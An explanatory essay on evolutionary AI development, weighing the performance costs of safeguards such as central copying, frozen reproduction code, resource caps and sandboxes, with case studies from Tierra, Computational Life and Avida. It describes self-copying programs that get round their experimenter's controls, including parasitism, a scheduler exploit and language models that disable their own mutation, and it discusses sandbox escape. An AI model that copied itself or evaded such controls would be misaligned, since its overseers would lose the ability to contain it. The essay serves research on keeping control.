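# What It Costs to Keep Human Control over Selection in Evolutionary AI Development

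## What it means for an experimenter to control selection

An evolutionary method searches for a good design by imitating natural selection. A computer holds a population of variants, which may be programs, prompts, neural networks or plans for robots. It copies some variants with small changes, discards others, and repeats the cycle until the developer is satisfied or runs out of money. The technique dates from the late twentieth century, when researchers transferred the principles of biological evolution to computer simulations (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, *Robot Evolution*, 2021). More recently, developers have applied it to AI systems themselves. A large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots, rewrites a program, the developer's tests score the rewrite, and good rewrites become starting points for others.

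An experimenter controls selection when the developer's own program or staff decide which variants to copy and which to remove. Under endogenous selection, variants spread because of what they themselves do to survive and copy themselves, without an outside score. Biological evolution works this way. It produced the human mind without scoring anything for intelligence, which is why some researchers want to imitate it closely and why keeping control might have drawbacks.

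### Where the safeguards act

Each cycle has four steps: variation, evaluation, copying and removal. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-improving population of coding agents, each an LLM with tools and instructions that let it edit software. A control program picks a parent from the archive, a stored collection of earlier variants, and copies its code. The parent reads the logs of its own past tests, proposes a new feature and edits the copy to add it (variation). The control program then runs the result on programming tasks (evaluation). Offspring that still run and can still edit code enter the archive, where they may become parents. The control program discards the rest (removal).

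Under central copying, only the developer's program can make a new copy of a variant. Eiben and colleagues propose a physical version for robots that evolve in the real world, in which all robot offspring would come from one reproduction centre. The centre could count the offspring, limit how many it builds in a day, test each one before release and, if necessary, shut down to halt evolution.

In explicit culling, the developer's program removes variants by a stated rule, such as lowest score or greatest age. Without such a rule, a variant lasts until a fault or a rival destroys it, so selection can favour durability.

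A capped resource pool is a fixed limit on the memory, computing time or population slots that all variants share. Once the population is full, each new copy must replace an old one. The cap limits how many variants there are but doesn't determine which ones. With central copying, it only keeps the population to a manageable size. But if variants copy themselves, the cap makes them compete for room, so it drives endogenous selection as well as containing it.

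Reproduction code has two parts. Parent selection is the rule that decides which existing variant to change next, and the meta agent is the part of a self-improving system that writes the changes. When reproduction code is frozen, the evolving systems can edit neither part. A developer can also freeze one and leave the other open to editing. Zhang and colleagues let their agents rewrite the code they use to make changes, but not the code that selects parents or maintains the archive.

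The whole cycle runs inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which evolving programs cannot reach outside systems. The other safeguards depend on it, because a variant that can reach an outside computer could copy itself there, whatever rules apply inside the sandbox. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that the simulated worlds of evolutionary robotics contain so little besides the task that harmful side effects are often impossible by definition. Robots that evolve in the real world lack this protection.

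A developer who keeps all five still does not control the outcome. The developer has to write a fitness function, the score by which the program ranks variants, and evolution is known for producing variants that score well without doing what the developer wanted. Lehman gives the example of Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for moving forward, hoping they would walk. Early attempts produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over or somersaulted in the right direction. Sims controlled selection, but his score rewarded falling forward as well as walking.

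### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels gave the two regimes their current names in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprinted, they define breeder scenarios as those in which humans impose fitness criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios as those in which selection arises from open environments and human control erodes. A dairy farmer is a breeder in this sense, whereas rats evolved without one. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three insist that even breeding can go wrong. How long a breeder's control can last remains in dispute.

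Real systems mix selection by the experimenter with selection by the environment. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry restates a view he developed with Simon Friederich that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and becomes less so the more an intelligent agent directs it from above. Some engineers combine the two kinds of selection on purpose. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, wanted robots that could both stay in working order and do a user's job, so they let the environment determine which robots survived and task performance determine which survivors became parents.

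If the difference is one of degree, somebody has to say how to measure it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that the breeder and ecosystem labels will be hard to govern by until regulators have measurable thresholds. They would examine a deployed system for five properties:

1. whether it can create new instances of itself;
2. whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
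3. whether it has a means of varying them;
4. what selection pressures act on it, among them benchmarks, market performance and evasion;
5. what access it has to browsers, cloud computers, robots and the like.

Central copying addresses the first of these, frozen reproduction code bears on the third, and a sandbox limits the fifth. The fourth is harder to address, because a developer may control every copy made in the laboratory and still respond to a market that rewards traits the developer never scored.

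### A worked example

Suppose a population has 10,000 slots, all full. A variant that copies itself 5% faster than the others, but is otherwise identical, holds 100 of them. Removal is random. After one generation, the variant holds about 105 slots, which looks like a minor change.

It is easiest to follow the odds, meaning the number of fast copiers divided by the number of the rest. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies them by 1.05. The fast copiers make up half the population when the odds reach 1, that is, after *T* generations, where

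1.05^*T* = 99, so *T* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94.

Biologists run the same relation backwards to measure selection in nature. *Differences in selective pressure on dhps and dhfr drug resistant mutations*, a study of malaria parasites in western Kenya, estimates the advantage *s* of a resistant strain from its frequency *p* at two times:

ln(1 + *s*) = (1/*T*) × [ln(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)) − ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁))].

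With *s* = 0.05, *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.5, the equation gives the same 94 generations. The trait takes about 49 generations to climb from 1% to 10% of the population, and by generation 188 it has reached 99%. A smaller advantage only slows the spread; with a 1% advantage, the trait takes about 462 generations to reach half the population. The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* explains that this holds when the types do not interact and crowding does not alter their relative growth. These conditions fail if, for example, some variants live off others.

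If the developer's program instead does all the copying, based on task score, the fast copier's speed at copying itself is never used. It scores the same as its neighbours and receives the same number of copies on average, so each generation multiplies its odds by 1 instead of 1.05. Its share may still rise or fall by chance, but the trait gives it no advantage. The advantage returns only if the score happens to reward the trait, for instance by counting how many operations a program completes per second, in which case the developer has selected for it, knowingly or not.

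### What a safeguard can cost

In the example, the developer loses nothing by handling copying centrally, because copying speed was useful only to the variant. In other cases, a safeguard may sacrifice something the developer wants. The safeguard cost is the performance or novelty lost by keeping a safeguard, compared with the same system without it at equal computing effort. The system may end at a lower final performance, or it may reach the same performance but need more computing to get there. It may also keep scoring well but lose lasting novelty, producing fewer new kinds of result over time.

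Final performance and speed are fairly easy to measure. *TurboEvolve* (2026), which compares ways for an LLM to evolve programs, reports the best score reached after 800 programs, averaged over runs. It also reports the area under the curve of scores along the way, which is larger when high scores come early. Lasting novelty has no comparable measure, and researchers disagree on how to define it.

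The right test is an ablation, an experiment that removes or fixes one component to see how much it contributed. Suppose a team unfreezes its reproduction code and the scores rise. If the unfrozen version also made twice as many LLM calls, the extra calls may explain the whole gain. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of control programs for mobile networks, avoids this problem. It compares seven configurations, each with ten runs of exactly 64 LLM proposals, and keeps the model, task prompt, evaluator and final selection rule the same throughout. The evolutionary versions kept improving as proposals accumulated, while repeatedly prompting the model gained little after the first draws. That experiment measured the benefit of evolution, but the same design would measure how much a safeguard such as central copying lowers scores if it compared runs with and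 without it.

Equal computing does not make a comparison fair if other conditions differ. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran one evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, on a circle-packing problem with two prompts. It found the best previously reported packing in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three with a bare prompt. When prompts were the same and each method had a $20 budget, a simple method that builds on a random subset of earlier working programs, without selecting by score, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. If choosing parents by score adds so little, restricting who chooses them is unlikely to worsen results much in short runs like these. However, the mobile-network study found a clear benefit from evolution, and Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run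 per problem, so it would be rash to generalise.

The most common reason ablations are scarce is that they take so much time and computing. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on a standard programming benchmark takes about two weeks. Switching five safeguards on and off in every combination gives 32 versions, and running each version ten times, one run after another, would take about twelve years. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source evolutionary coding agent, calls a full grid of ablations over problems, components and underlying LLMs "combinatorially expensive", and concentrates its most detailed ablations on a single model. Another obstacle is that some code is secret. Google DeepMind has not published the code of AlphaEvolve, its program-evolving system, so outside researchers cannot rerun it under matched conditions, and both *CodeEvolve* and *TurboEvolve* rely on its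 reported scores.

Safeguards are also poor candidates for ablation. Researchers remove a component to show that their invention needed it, and few regard a sandbox as part of the invention. Some safeguards also can't be removed without turning the system into a different one. To remove central copying, for example, a developer must first give the variants some way to copy themselves. Frozen reproduction code is the easiest safeguard to test, and Zhang and colleagues did run a version of their system in which the meta agent stayed fixed.

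### Control against creativity

With so little direct measurement, expectations about safeguard cost rest largely on a general argument. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, hold that there is a fundamental tension between creativity and control in open-ended search, the kind that aims to keep producing new and increasingly complex results without a fixed end. (Jeff Clune later became one of the senior authors of *Darwin Gödel Machine*.)

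Ecoffet and colleagues start from what a developer rewards. In directed search, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is more of a guess about what will lead to creativity. Biological evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, and intelligence was one of the results. The products of the search then acquire their own aims, which may differ from what was rewarded, as when humans invented birth control. The developer is therefore two steps removed from the result, and small changes in the starting conditions can have large, unforeseen effects. Ecoffet and colleagues think much of the value of open-ended search also comes from this lack of control. They compare two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets its scientists study anything and share everything, and risks discovering new weapons along the way. The other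 has a central agency that dictates what scientists work on and restricts what they tell each other, and it hardly progresses.

The comparison conflates central copying with a narrow fitness function. The central agency stifles its scientists by limiting what they may pursue. The closest equivalent in an evolutionary system is a narrow fitness function, but a developer can copy centrally without one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control program gives every agent in the archive some chance of becoming a parent, including agents that score badly. A developer could go further and select for novelty alone while still making every copy. The argument is stronger against the hope that a selection rule written in advance will keep selecting what is valuable as the system changes.

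In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) take up that point, restating that open-ended AI "trades control for creativity, requiring continually updated guidance". They argue that without a fixed objective, such a system can reach solutions that no one could have specified, but is hard to steer for the same reason. Because agents and environment both keep changing, constraints that worked earlier may stop working. They also propose a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. This trade-off resembles the three forms of safeguard cost, but their evidence for it is thin. They cite the agent platform OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. The example shows growth outpacing security, but without a more tightly controlled version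 of OpenClaw for comparison, nobody can say how much novelty would have been lost with better security.

Gideoni and colleagues offer firmer support for a related claim, that current systems are open-ended only within limits because humans fix the parts that matter most, namely the problem statement and the means of evaluation. When they reformulated one of their mathematical problems so that programs could search a wider class of functions, every method beat its earlier result by more than search alone had achieved under the old formulation. However, a developer could widen both the problem statement and the means of evaluation without giving up any of the five safeguards.

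Ecoffet and colleagues say the evidence does not settle whether the tension can be resolved. In their examples from biology, breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that Australia imported to control pests left the pests alone and ravaged the local ecology. They also suggest having people choose which variants breed, and they cite early experiments in which human choices made a search for novelty more efficient instead of slowing it down. But Lehman had noted a year earlier that people who breed programs by hand find the work monotonous and tire of it, so the method scales only if many people share the job or a trained model stands in for their judgement.

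## Tierra: self-copying programs in a capped, sealed memory

The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted neither a person nor a scoring program to choose the parents. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that if evolving programs cannot copy themselves, the simulator has to fix the rule of selection in advance, and that such artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". His system, Tierra (Spanish for Earth), therefore gave up the safeguard of central copying and put the copying code inside the evolving programs, where mutation could change it. Ray kept the other three safeguards: a fixed memory, a queue for removing programs, and a virtual computer that served as a sandbox.

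### How the programs copied themselves

Ray wrote one program by hand, an 80-instruction ancestor that only copied itself. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1992) describes the steps. The ancestor searches memory for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to find its length. It reserves a free block of that length, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and issues a command to divide. The copy then becomes a separate program with its own virtual processor, and the parent starts making another copy. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one.

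In most runs the programs shared a memory of about 60,000 instructions. They could read and run one another's code but not overwrite it. A scheduler gave each program a short turn on the real processor. Ray could make the length of the turn proportional to the program's length raised to a power *p*. With *p* = 1, selection favours neither long nor short programs. With *p* below 1, it favours short ones, because they get more processor time per instruction.

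The operating system also introduced the mutations. It flipped about one bit somewhere in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed, and one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

When the memory was about 80% full, the "reaper" began removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom. A program moved up when it made errors and down when it correctly executed either of two difficult instructions, so old and faulty programs were usually removed first. This is explicit culling, although it isn't based on usefulness. Ray had given up choosing parents, but he still set the length of each turn, the mutation rate and the order of removal, all of which affected which programs spread.

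### What free copying produced

A single flipped bit can turn the ancestor's offspring into parasites. Instruction 42 is part of the pattern that marks the start of the copying code. If its lowest bit flips, the pattern becomes the one that marks the end of the program. The mutant measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring contains only the first 45, without the copying code. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but when it calls for copying code, the system searches the surrounding memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions in each direction, and runs the matching code of an intact neighbour. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions.

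Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites. Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of these programs, and the parasite reproduced a little and vanished, whereas it coexisted with the ancestor indefinitely. Later a 51-instruction parasite overcame the resistance. Ray tested fifteen variants of that length, and only one could overcome it.

Some programs of 80 instructions went further and exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying code, these programs took over its processor and made it copy them instead, which drove the parasites to extinction. In the uniform population that remained, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass the processor back. Finally, 27-instruction programs appeared between these neighbours and intercepted the processor as it passed.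 The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions, or roughly 17 hours on Ray's larger computers, which ran a million instructions a minute.

The programs also evolved to copy themselves more efficiently. Under selection for small size, the shortest had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles to make a copy, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many. In a run of fifteen billion instructions, another program evolved a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. It copied three instructions on each pass through the loop instead of one, which reduced the cycles needed per instruction from ten to six.

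Freezing the copying code would have prevented all of this, since each of these programs either changed the copying code or exploited another program's. But none of them did anything for a user. Ray called them "wild" algorithms that do no useful work, and suggested giving extra processor time to programs that performed a task. The later system Avida adopted this idea.

Ray's remaining controls were also weaker than they looked. When he wanted to study the populations without further evolution, setting the mutation rate to zero did not stop it. Parasites copied sloppily and moved pieces of code between programs, so evolution continued until he also required offspring to match their parents. The program with the unrolled loop had meanwhile evolved a way to double its share of processor time. The total stayed fixed, but Ray's scheduler no longer had sole control over how it was divided.

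### Where novelty levelled off

When selection favored small size, runs that differed only in their random numbers stopped shrinking at different program lengths. One reached 22 instructions, while others stuck at 27 or 30 however long they continued. Ray attributes this to each run reaching a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though better designs exist elsewhere.

Runs that favoured no particular size were less predictable. Programs stayed near the ancestor's length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to 400 to 800 instructions long within another one or two million. Two of these populations later died out, after their most common programs had grown to between 700 and 1,400 instructions with no change in the mutation rate. Ray suspected that programs this long could hardly copy themselves accurately, and the arithmetic supports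 this. At one error per 1,000 copied instructions, an 80-instruction program copies itself perfectly about 92% of the time (0.999^80), but a 1,000-instruction program does so only about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). This is a small example of the problem Sheth and colleagues describe, in which a fixed constraint stops working because the system has changed.

Ray gave a harsher verdict in *Evolution of Complexity* (2000), writing that after a long and rich period Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". Communities of programs arguably became more complex before the stall, but individual programs generally did not. Ray based this judgement on watching runs, without the statistical tests of unending novelty that other researchers later applied to artificial evolution.

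Five years earlier, Ray (1995) had already argued in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* that, on a single machine, a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copies itself quickly is unbeatable, because anything more elaborate takes longer to copy and gains nothing in return. If that is right, the stall came from a uniform environment that rewarded only fast copying, not from the memory cap or the sandbox.

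### A wider habitat

The proposal's remedy was Network Tierra. Thousands of people would run Tierra in the background on their connected computers, and programs could sense conditions on other machines and send their offspring there. Spare processor time would vary with the owners' habits and rise at night, so a program that could find idle machines might outcompete one that only copied quickly. Under Ray's plan, the developer would give up control of copying only during the search for useful programs. People would breed the useful programs they found on the network and "neuter" them before delivery, so that customers' copies could neither multiply nor mutate.

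Ray again started with a hand-written ancestor, this time with two kinds of "cell", strands of the program that run at the same time but execute different code. One kind copied the program, and the other compared machines to determine where to send the offspring.

At first the sensing code was faulty, and selection eliminated it. Ray (1998), in *Non-functional Sensory System*, describes programs with only copying cells, which had multiplied to the system's limit of 256. After he repaired the code, the sensing cells persisted. Ray (1998), in *Functional Sensory System*, reports that both kinds of cell stayed in groups of 4 to 32, far below the limit, and that the programs evolved various new rules for choosing a machine. Some genes were duplicated, and the two copies came to differ in function, which biologists consider an important route to complexity in nature. By 2000, the sensing cells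 had split into two types that did different work, raising the number of cell types from two to three.

The richer environment thus preserved the complexity that Ray had written by hand and led to one more division of labour. He had hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 600 million years ago by his dating, and three cell types fell far short of that. Programs with faulty sensors and programs with working ones both had the network's extra memory and processors, but only those with working sensors, which could use the differences between machines, remained complex. This fits Ray's view that simply enlarging the original Tierra would not have ended the stasis. He was less sure what would. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* (1998), he allowed that digital evolution might need far more space and time, or that computers might be too poor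 a medium to support evolution as rich as that of living things.

### Whether the sandbox was safe, and what it cost

Ray was asking strangers to run freely copying programs on their computers, so he had to argue that this was safe. He argued that Tierran programs consist of instructions for a computer that exists only as software, so to a real processor they are data, as harmless as the numbers in a spreadsheet. Ordinary software that did not evolve would carry every message on the network, and only between machines running Tierra. He compared this software to a mail program, which safely carries messages from people whom nobody controls. He also planned to limit how much each program could send. Sun Microsystems hired a security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project.

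The argument is sound only if the software that runs the virtual computer has no exploitable faults. That software did not evolve, but it constantly ran mutants that could trigger its faults. The first network trial with mutation switched on, in May 1996, soon crashed with memory errors, and the mutants exposed faults in several new, untested instructions. A crash is much less serious than an escape, but it means that mutants could make the software behave in ways its programmers never intended. The comparison with mail isn't very reassuring either, since the internet worm of 1988 spread partly through a flaw in a mail program.

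Ray (1994), in *Living Together*, saw a second safeguard in ordinary machine code, which he thought was probably too brittle to evolve because nearly every random change breaks it. He admitted that nobody had tested this, and he still wanted freely evolving programs confined, with few connections to outside devices, at least until researchers understood what the programs could do.

The sandbox made Tierra slower. Ray estimated that a real computer built on Tierra's design would run about 100 times faster than the simulation. Not all of that slowdown should be attributed to the safeguard, because the virtual computer also provided a language designed to survive mutation, with only 32 instructions and with patterns in place of exact addresses. If ordinary machine code really could not evolve, Ray had no faster, unsealed version of Tierra to give up. A purpose-built chip would also have recovered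 the speed while keeping part of the protection, because other processors still could not have run the programs.

### Self-copiers without an ancestor

Ray started with a program that could already copy itself, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes. Its memory held 2^17 (131,072) programs of 64 bytes each, in a minimal language with ten instructions. In each round, or epoch, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the combined code for a limited number of steps, and splits it again. Because instructions and data occupy the same bytes, a program can rewrite itself or its partner while it runs. The system has no fitness function and never adds or removes a program, so a successful self-copier spreads by overwriting its partner.

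To detect a takeover, the researchers use a measure they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = *H* − *K*/*n*.

Here *H* is the Shannon entropy per byte, which is high when the bytes, taken one at a time, are hard to predict. *K* is the length of the shortest description of the whole memory, estimated by compressing it, and *n* is the number of bytes. Random bytes do not compress, so the result is near zero. A memory full of copies of one varied program compresses very well, so the result is high.

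Self-copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. They arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other, and they appeared even with random mutation switched off. The team never saw one arise in another language, SUBLEQ, where the shortest handwritten self-copier is much longer than in the other languages. Endogenous selection can therefore begin without a designer if a working copier is short enough to arise by accident. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that John Koza had earlier found self-copying programs by random search in Lisp.

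Agüera y Arcas and colleagues obtained similar results with the instruction sets of two real processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080. This counts against Ray's hope that brittle machine code would be a barrier in itself. It doesn't weaken his main argument, because the Z80 programs ran inside an emulator, which is software that imitates the chip.

### What the memory cap did

In *Computational Life*, the population is fixed, so each new copy destroys another program, and programs compete without a reaper. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute the complex dynamics in their system and its predecessors to competition for scarce space and running time. In Tierra, crowding also put parasites close enough to their hosts to use the hosts' copying code. When hosts became scarce, parasites failed to find that code, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered.

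Fast copiers would gain a growing share of memory even without a cap, because they multiply faster. The cap adds extinction, which on its own reduces variety. Ray put self-copying programs of 20 different lengths into one memory, with mutation off, and after 30 million executed instructions only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's. Although this is only a single pair of runs, it is the closest thing to an ablation in Tierra's early record. It suggests that parasitism, which free access to other programs' code made possible, maintained the variety.

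Scarcity put pressure on programs in other capped systems too, but the results were much duller. In Walter Fontana's "Turing gas", small functions act on one another to produce new ones, and each new function replaces an existing one, so the total stays fixed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recount that the whole population often converged on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives and so copies itself trivially. In Coreworld, where programs shared memory and a limited supply of energy, two-instruction copiers often took over. Copying in Tierra was harder, and programs could use each other's code to do it, which left more room for competition.

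A direct test would run the same system with several memory sizes and hold everything else constant. Ray varied the mutation rate, the bias towards short or long programs, and the presence of parasites, but did not report a comparison of memory sizes. Network Tierra enlarged the space but also changed the ancestor and the environment. No one can test Tierra without a cap, because every computer has finite memory, so a test can only measure what is lost under one cap compared with a larger one.

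## Avida: setting mutation, resources and death from outside

Christoph Adami and colleagues introduced Avida in 1994. As in Tierra, the programs copy themselves and nobody chooses the parents. But the experimenter sets how often copying errors occur, which tasks are rewarded with extra processor time, how much of each resource flows in and how programs die. The experimenter can change each setting separately, which makes it practical to test one control at a time.

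### How the system works

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes the version used in Avida's best-known experiment. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and it runs on its own virtual processor. The hand-written ancestor has 50 instructions. Fifteen copy the program, and the other 35 do nothing, which leaves room for mutations to build new functions. Each copied instruction has a 0.25% chance of changing into another, and each copy has a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The ancestor's offspring therefore carry 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations on average.

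The population occupies a grid of 3,600 cells, with one program in each. An offspring is placed at random in its parent's cell or one of the eight around it, and the program already there dies. Unlike removal by Tierra's reaper, this doesn't depend on the program's age or errors. Some later experiments also remove any program that executes 2,000 instructions without producing offspring.

Programs earn processor time by performing logic functions on strings of 32 bits. Their only logical instruction is "nand", which returns 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise, so they must build every other function from it. The experimenter multiplies a program's speed by 2^*n* for each function it performs, where *n* is the smallest number of nand operations the function needs. The simplest functions double the speed. The hardest, EQU ("equals"), marks the positions at which two strings agree. It needs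 five nand operations, so it multiplies speed by 32. Because the rewards multiply, a program that performs all nine functions runs 2^25, or about 34 million, times as fast as one of the same length that performs none.

In Avida, the experimenter sets how programs are scored, but a high score only gives a program more processor time, which it must still use to copy itself. The experimenter no longer copies programs centrally and lets mutation alter their copying code, but still caps the population and keeps the programs in a sandbox.

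### Rewarding simple functions

Lenski and Ofria's team started 50 populations from the same ancestor, which could perform no logic functions, and ran each for about 16,000 ancestral generations. The logic function EQU evolved in 23 of them. In the population the team studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions that had evolved earlier.

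The team then removed one or two of the eight simpler rewards, in each of the 36 possible combinations, and ran ten populations for each. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, or 34% compared with 46% before, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.08). When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these populations tried more genomes. They averaged about 21.5 million different genomes, compared with 12.2 million under the full set of rewards, because their genomes were smaller and their generations shorter.

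The experimenter therefore had to reward some intermediate steps but did not need to know the right ones. The team tested six, seven or eight simpler rewards and then none, so it is unclear how many are enough. The size of the rewards matters too. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, found that no new functions evolved when each function raised fitness by about 7.5% or less, and only half evolved at about 20%. Sanford is a critic of evolutionary theory, so their wider conclusions about biology call for caution, but the measurement is consistent with the other evidence.

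The populations rewarded only for EQU also bear on the argument that control stifles creativity. They copied themselves freely but still failed to evolve EQU, because no other function earned a reward. A narrow fitness function can stop progress even when the developer has no control over copying.

### Self-copying compared with central copying

Avida's programs copy themselves in all these runs, so the results don't show what would have been lost with central copying. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) compares self-copying with central copying in an extension of the system from *Computational Life*. The experiment started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs, divided among 32 niches, each with a different polynomial to calculate. A program that calculated its polynomial correctly for three sample inputs was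 much more likely to interact with another program, but it still had to copy itself.

Their results agree with the EQU experiment. When the team gave the whole population a single polynomial at a time, it solved at most 15 of the 32, all of them simple. Partial credit for near misses did not help. Populations split among the niches did far better, as long as programs occasionally interacted across niches. Solutions to easy polynomials spread to niches with harder ones, where they served as starting points.

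In the comparison, the researchers made the system itself copy one program exactly over the other. Populations with this central copying solved more of the harder tasks. A likely reason is that self-copying programs had to fit both the copying code and the calculation into 32 bytes. In the self-copying runs, the number of solved tasks fell when a copier that filled the whole program took over, and recovered when one that needed only a few bytes replaced it.

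Self-copying populations varied more in one respect, reaching the same task through a wider range of earlier tasks from run to run. Raising the mutation rate under central copying did not eliminate this difference. Central copying thus improved performance but reduced the variety of routes to it. Because the experiment used a fixed list of 32 polynomials, it could not show whether the extra routes would eventually lead to anything new. The centrally copied programs also lost the ability to rewrite themselves during testing, so the experiment removed more than self-copying alone.

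### Mutation rates that evolve too low

An experimenter can set the mutation rate or let each program carry its own rate and pass it on. The mutation rate affects how much offspring differ from their parents, so fixing it from outside keeps one part of the reproduction code from evolving. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) compared the two arrangements in Avida in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*.

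The first experiments tested 15 fixed mutation rates to find the best one. The rates ranged from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, with 50 populations at each rate and about 15,000 generations per run. Genomes stayed at 100 instructions, and the environment rewarded 77 logic functions, more than any population ever evolved. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation.

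The researchers then let the mutation rate evolve. Each time a program replicated, its rate had a 50% chance of shifting up or down, typically by several per cent. They started 50 populations well above the best rate and 50 well below it. In both sets, the rate ended far below the best one, and the populations that started high passed through the best rate on the way down.

| Mutation rate | Final fitness (log₁₀, relative to the ancestor) | Equivalent number of doublings |
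|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.6 | 14.45 | 48 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

Each new function doubled a program's speed, so the last column roughly shows how much more the fixed-rate populations had achieved.

Selection favoured low rates because harmful mutations take effect immediately, while useful ones take time to appear. At 4.6 mutations per 100-instruction genome, each instruction has a 4.6% chance of changing, so only about 0.954^100, or 0.9%, of offspring are exact copies of their parents. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and a program that never mutates loses no offspring to them. Clune and colleagues confirmed this advantage by having programs with a mutation rate of zero compete against otherwise identical programs with the best long-term rate, 4.6. The non-mutating programs drove the others extinct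 within 40 generations in all 50 runs. In separate populations, the rate of 4.6 gave the highest fitness only from about generation 230, long after the programs with that rate had died out in the competitions.

The outcome depends on the fitness landscape, which describes how fitness changes from one design to its neighbours. On a rugged landscape, programs must pass through worse designs, called valleys, to reach better ones. Clune and colleagues built a simplified version of Avida in which they could set the width of the valley. With no valley or a narrow one, evolved mutation rates came close to the best fixed rate, and these populations ended slightly fitter than those with a fixed rate. With wide valleys, the evolved rates fell far too low. A lower rate makes a successful crossing rarer, which gives programs with still lower rates more time to take over.

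The result held when the researchers changed the ancestor, the number of rewarded functions, the speed of environmental change and how the rates themselves mutated. But it does not hold in every system. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* (2010) describes David Earl and Michael Deem's simulation of protein evolution, in which selection favoured larger genetic changes when the environment shifted faster or further.

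On rugged problems, then, this safeguard improved performance, since populations did much better when they could not edit their own mutation rate. The comparison somewhat favors the fixed rate, because the researchers found the best rate only by trying 15 of them, and a developer would have to run a similar search. Even so, they expect high fixed rates to often outperform evolved ones on complex problems, and they cite earlier engineers whose self-adjusting rates worked on toy problems but gave disappointing results on harder ones.

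Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found a more extreme case in tiny language models with about 10,800 adjustable weights. Each model writes a short program that copies the model's weights into a child and changes a few of them at random. The program also contains a controller for a block-catching task, on which fitness depends. At the highest of four mutation rates, most of 100 populations died out because mutations broke the copying program faster than selection could remove the damage. Twelve populations survived by ceasing to mutate. In these populations, two altered characters had turned the rest of the line that changes the weights into a comment, which a computer ignores, so every child was an exact copy. Such models spread because none of their children were broken, but they could no longer adapt.

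Hintze tried to prevent the freeze by giving zero fitness to any child identical to its parent. All 80 further populations died out, either because damage accumulated or because too few children differed from their parents. A mutation rate fixed from outside would have prevented the freeze, though one set too high could still have destroyed the population.

### When scarcity raises diversity

In the EQU experiment, rewards never ran out, no matter how many programs earned them. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) used rewards that could run out. Each of nine logic functions drew on its own resource, which flowed in at a constant rate, and each program gained less as more programs used it. The researchers varied the inflow over six orders of magnitude, with 25 populations at each level. They held every population at 3,000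 programs, and each new program replaced another at random.

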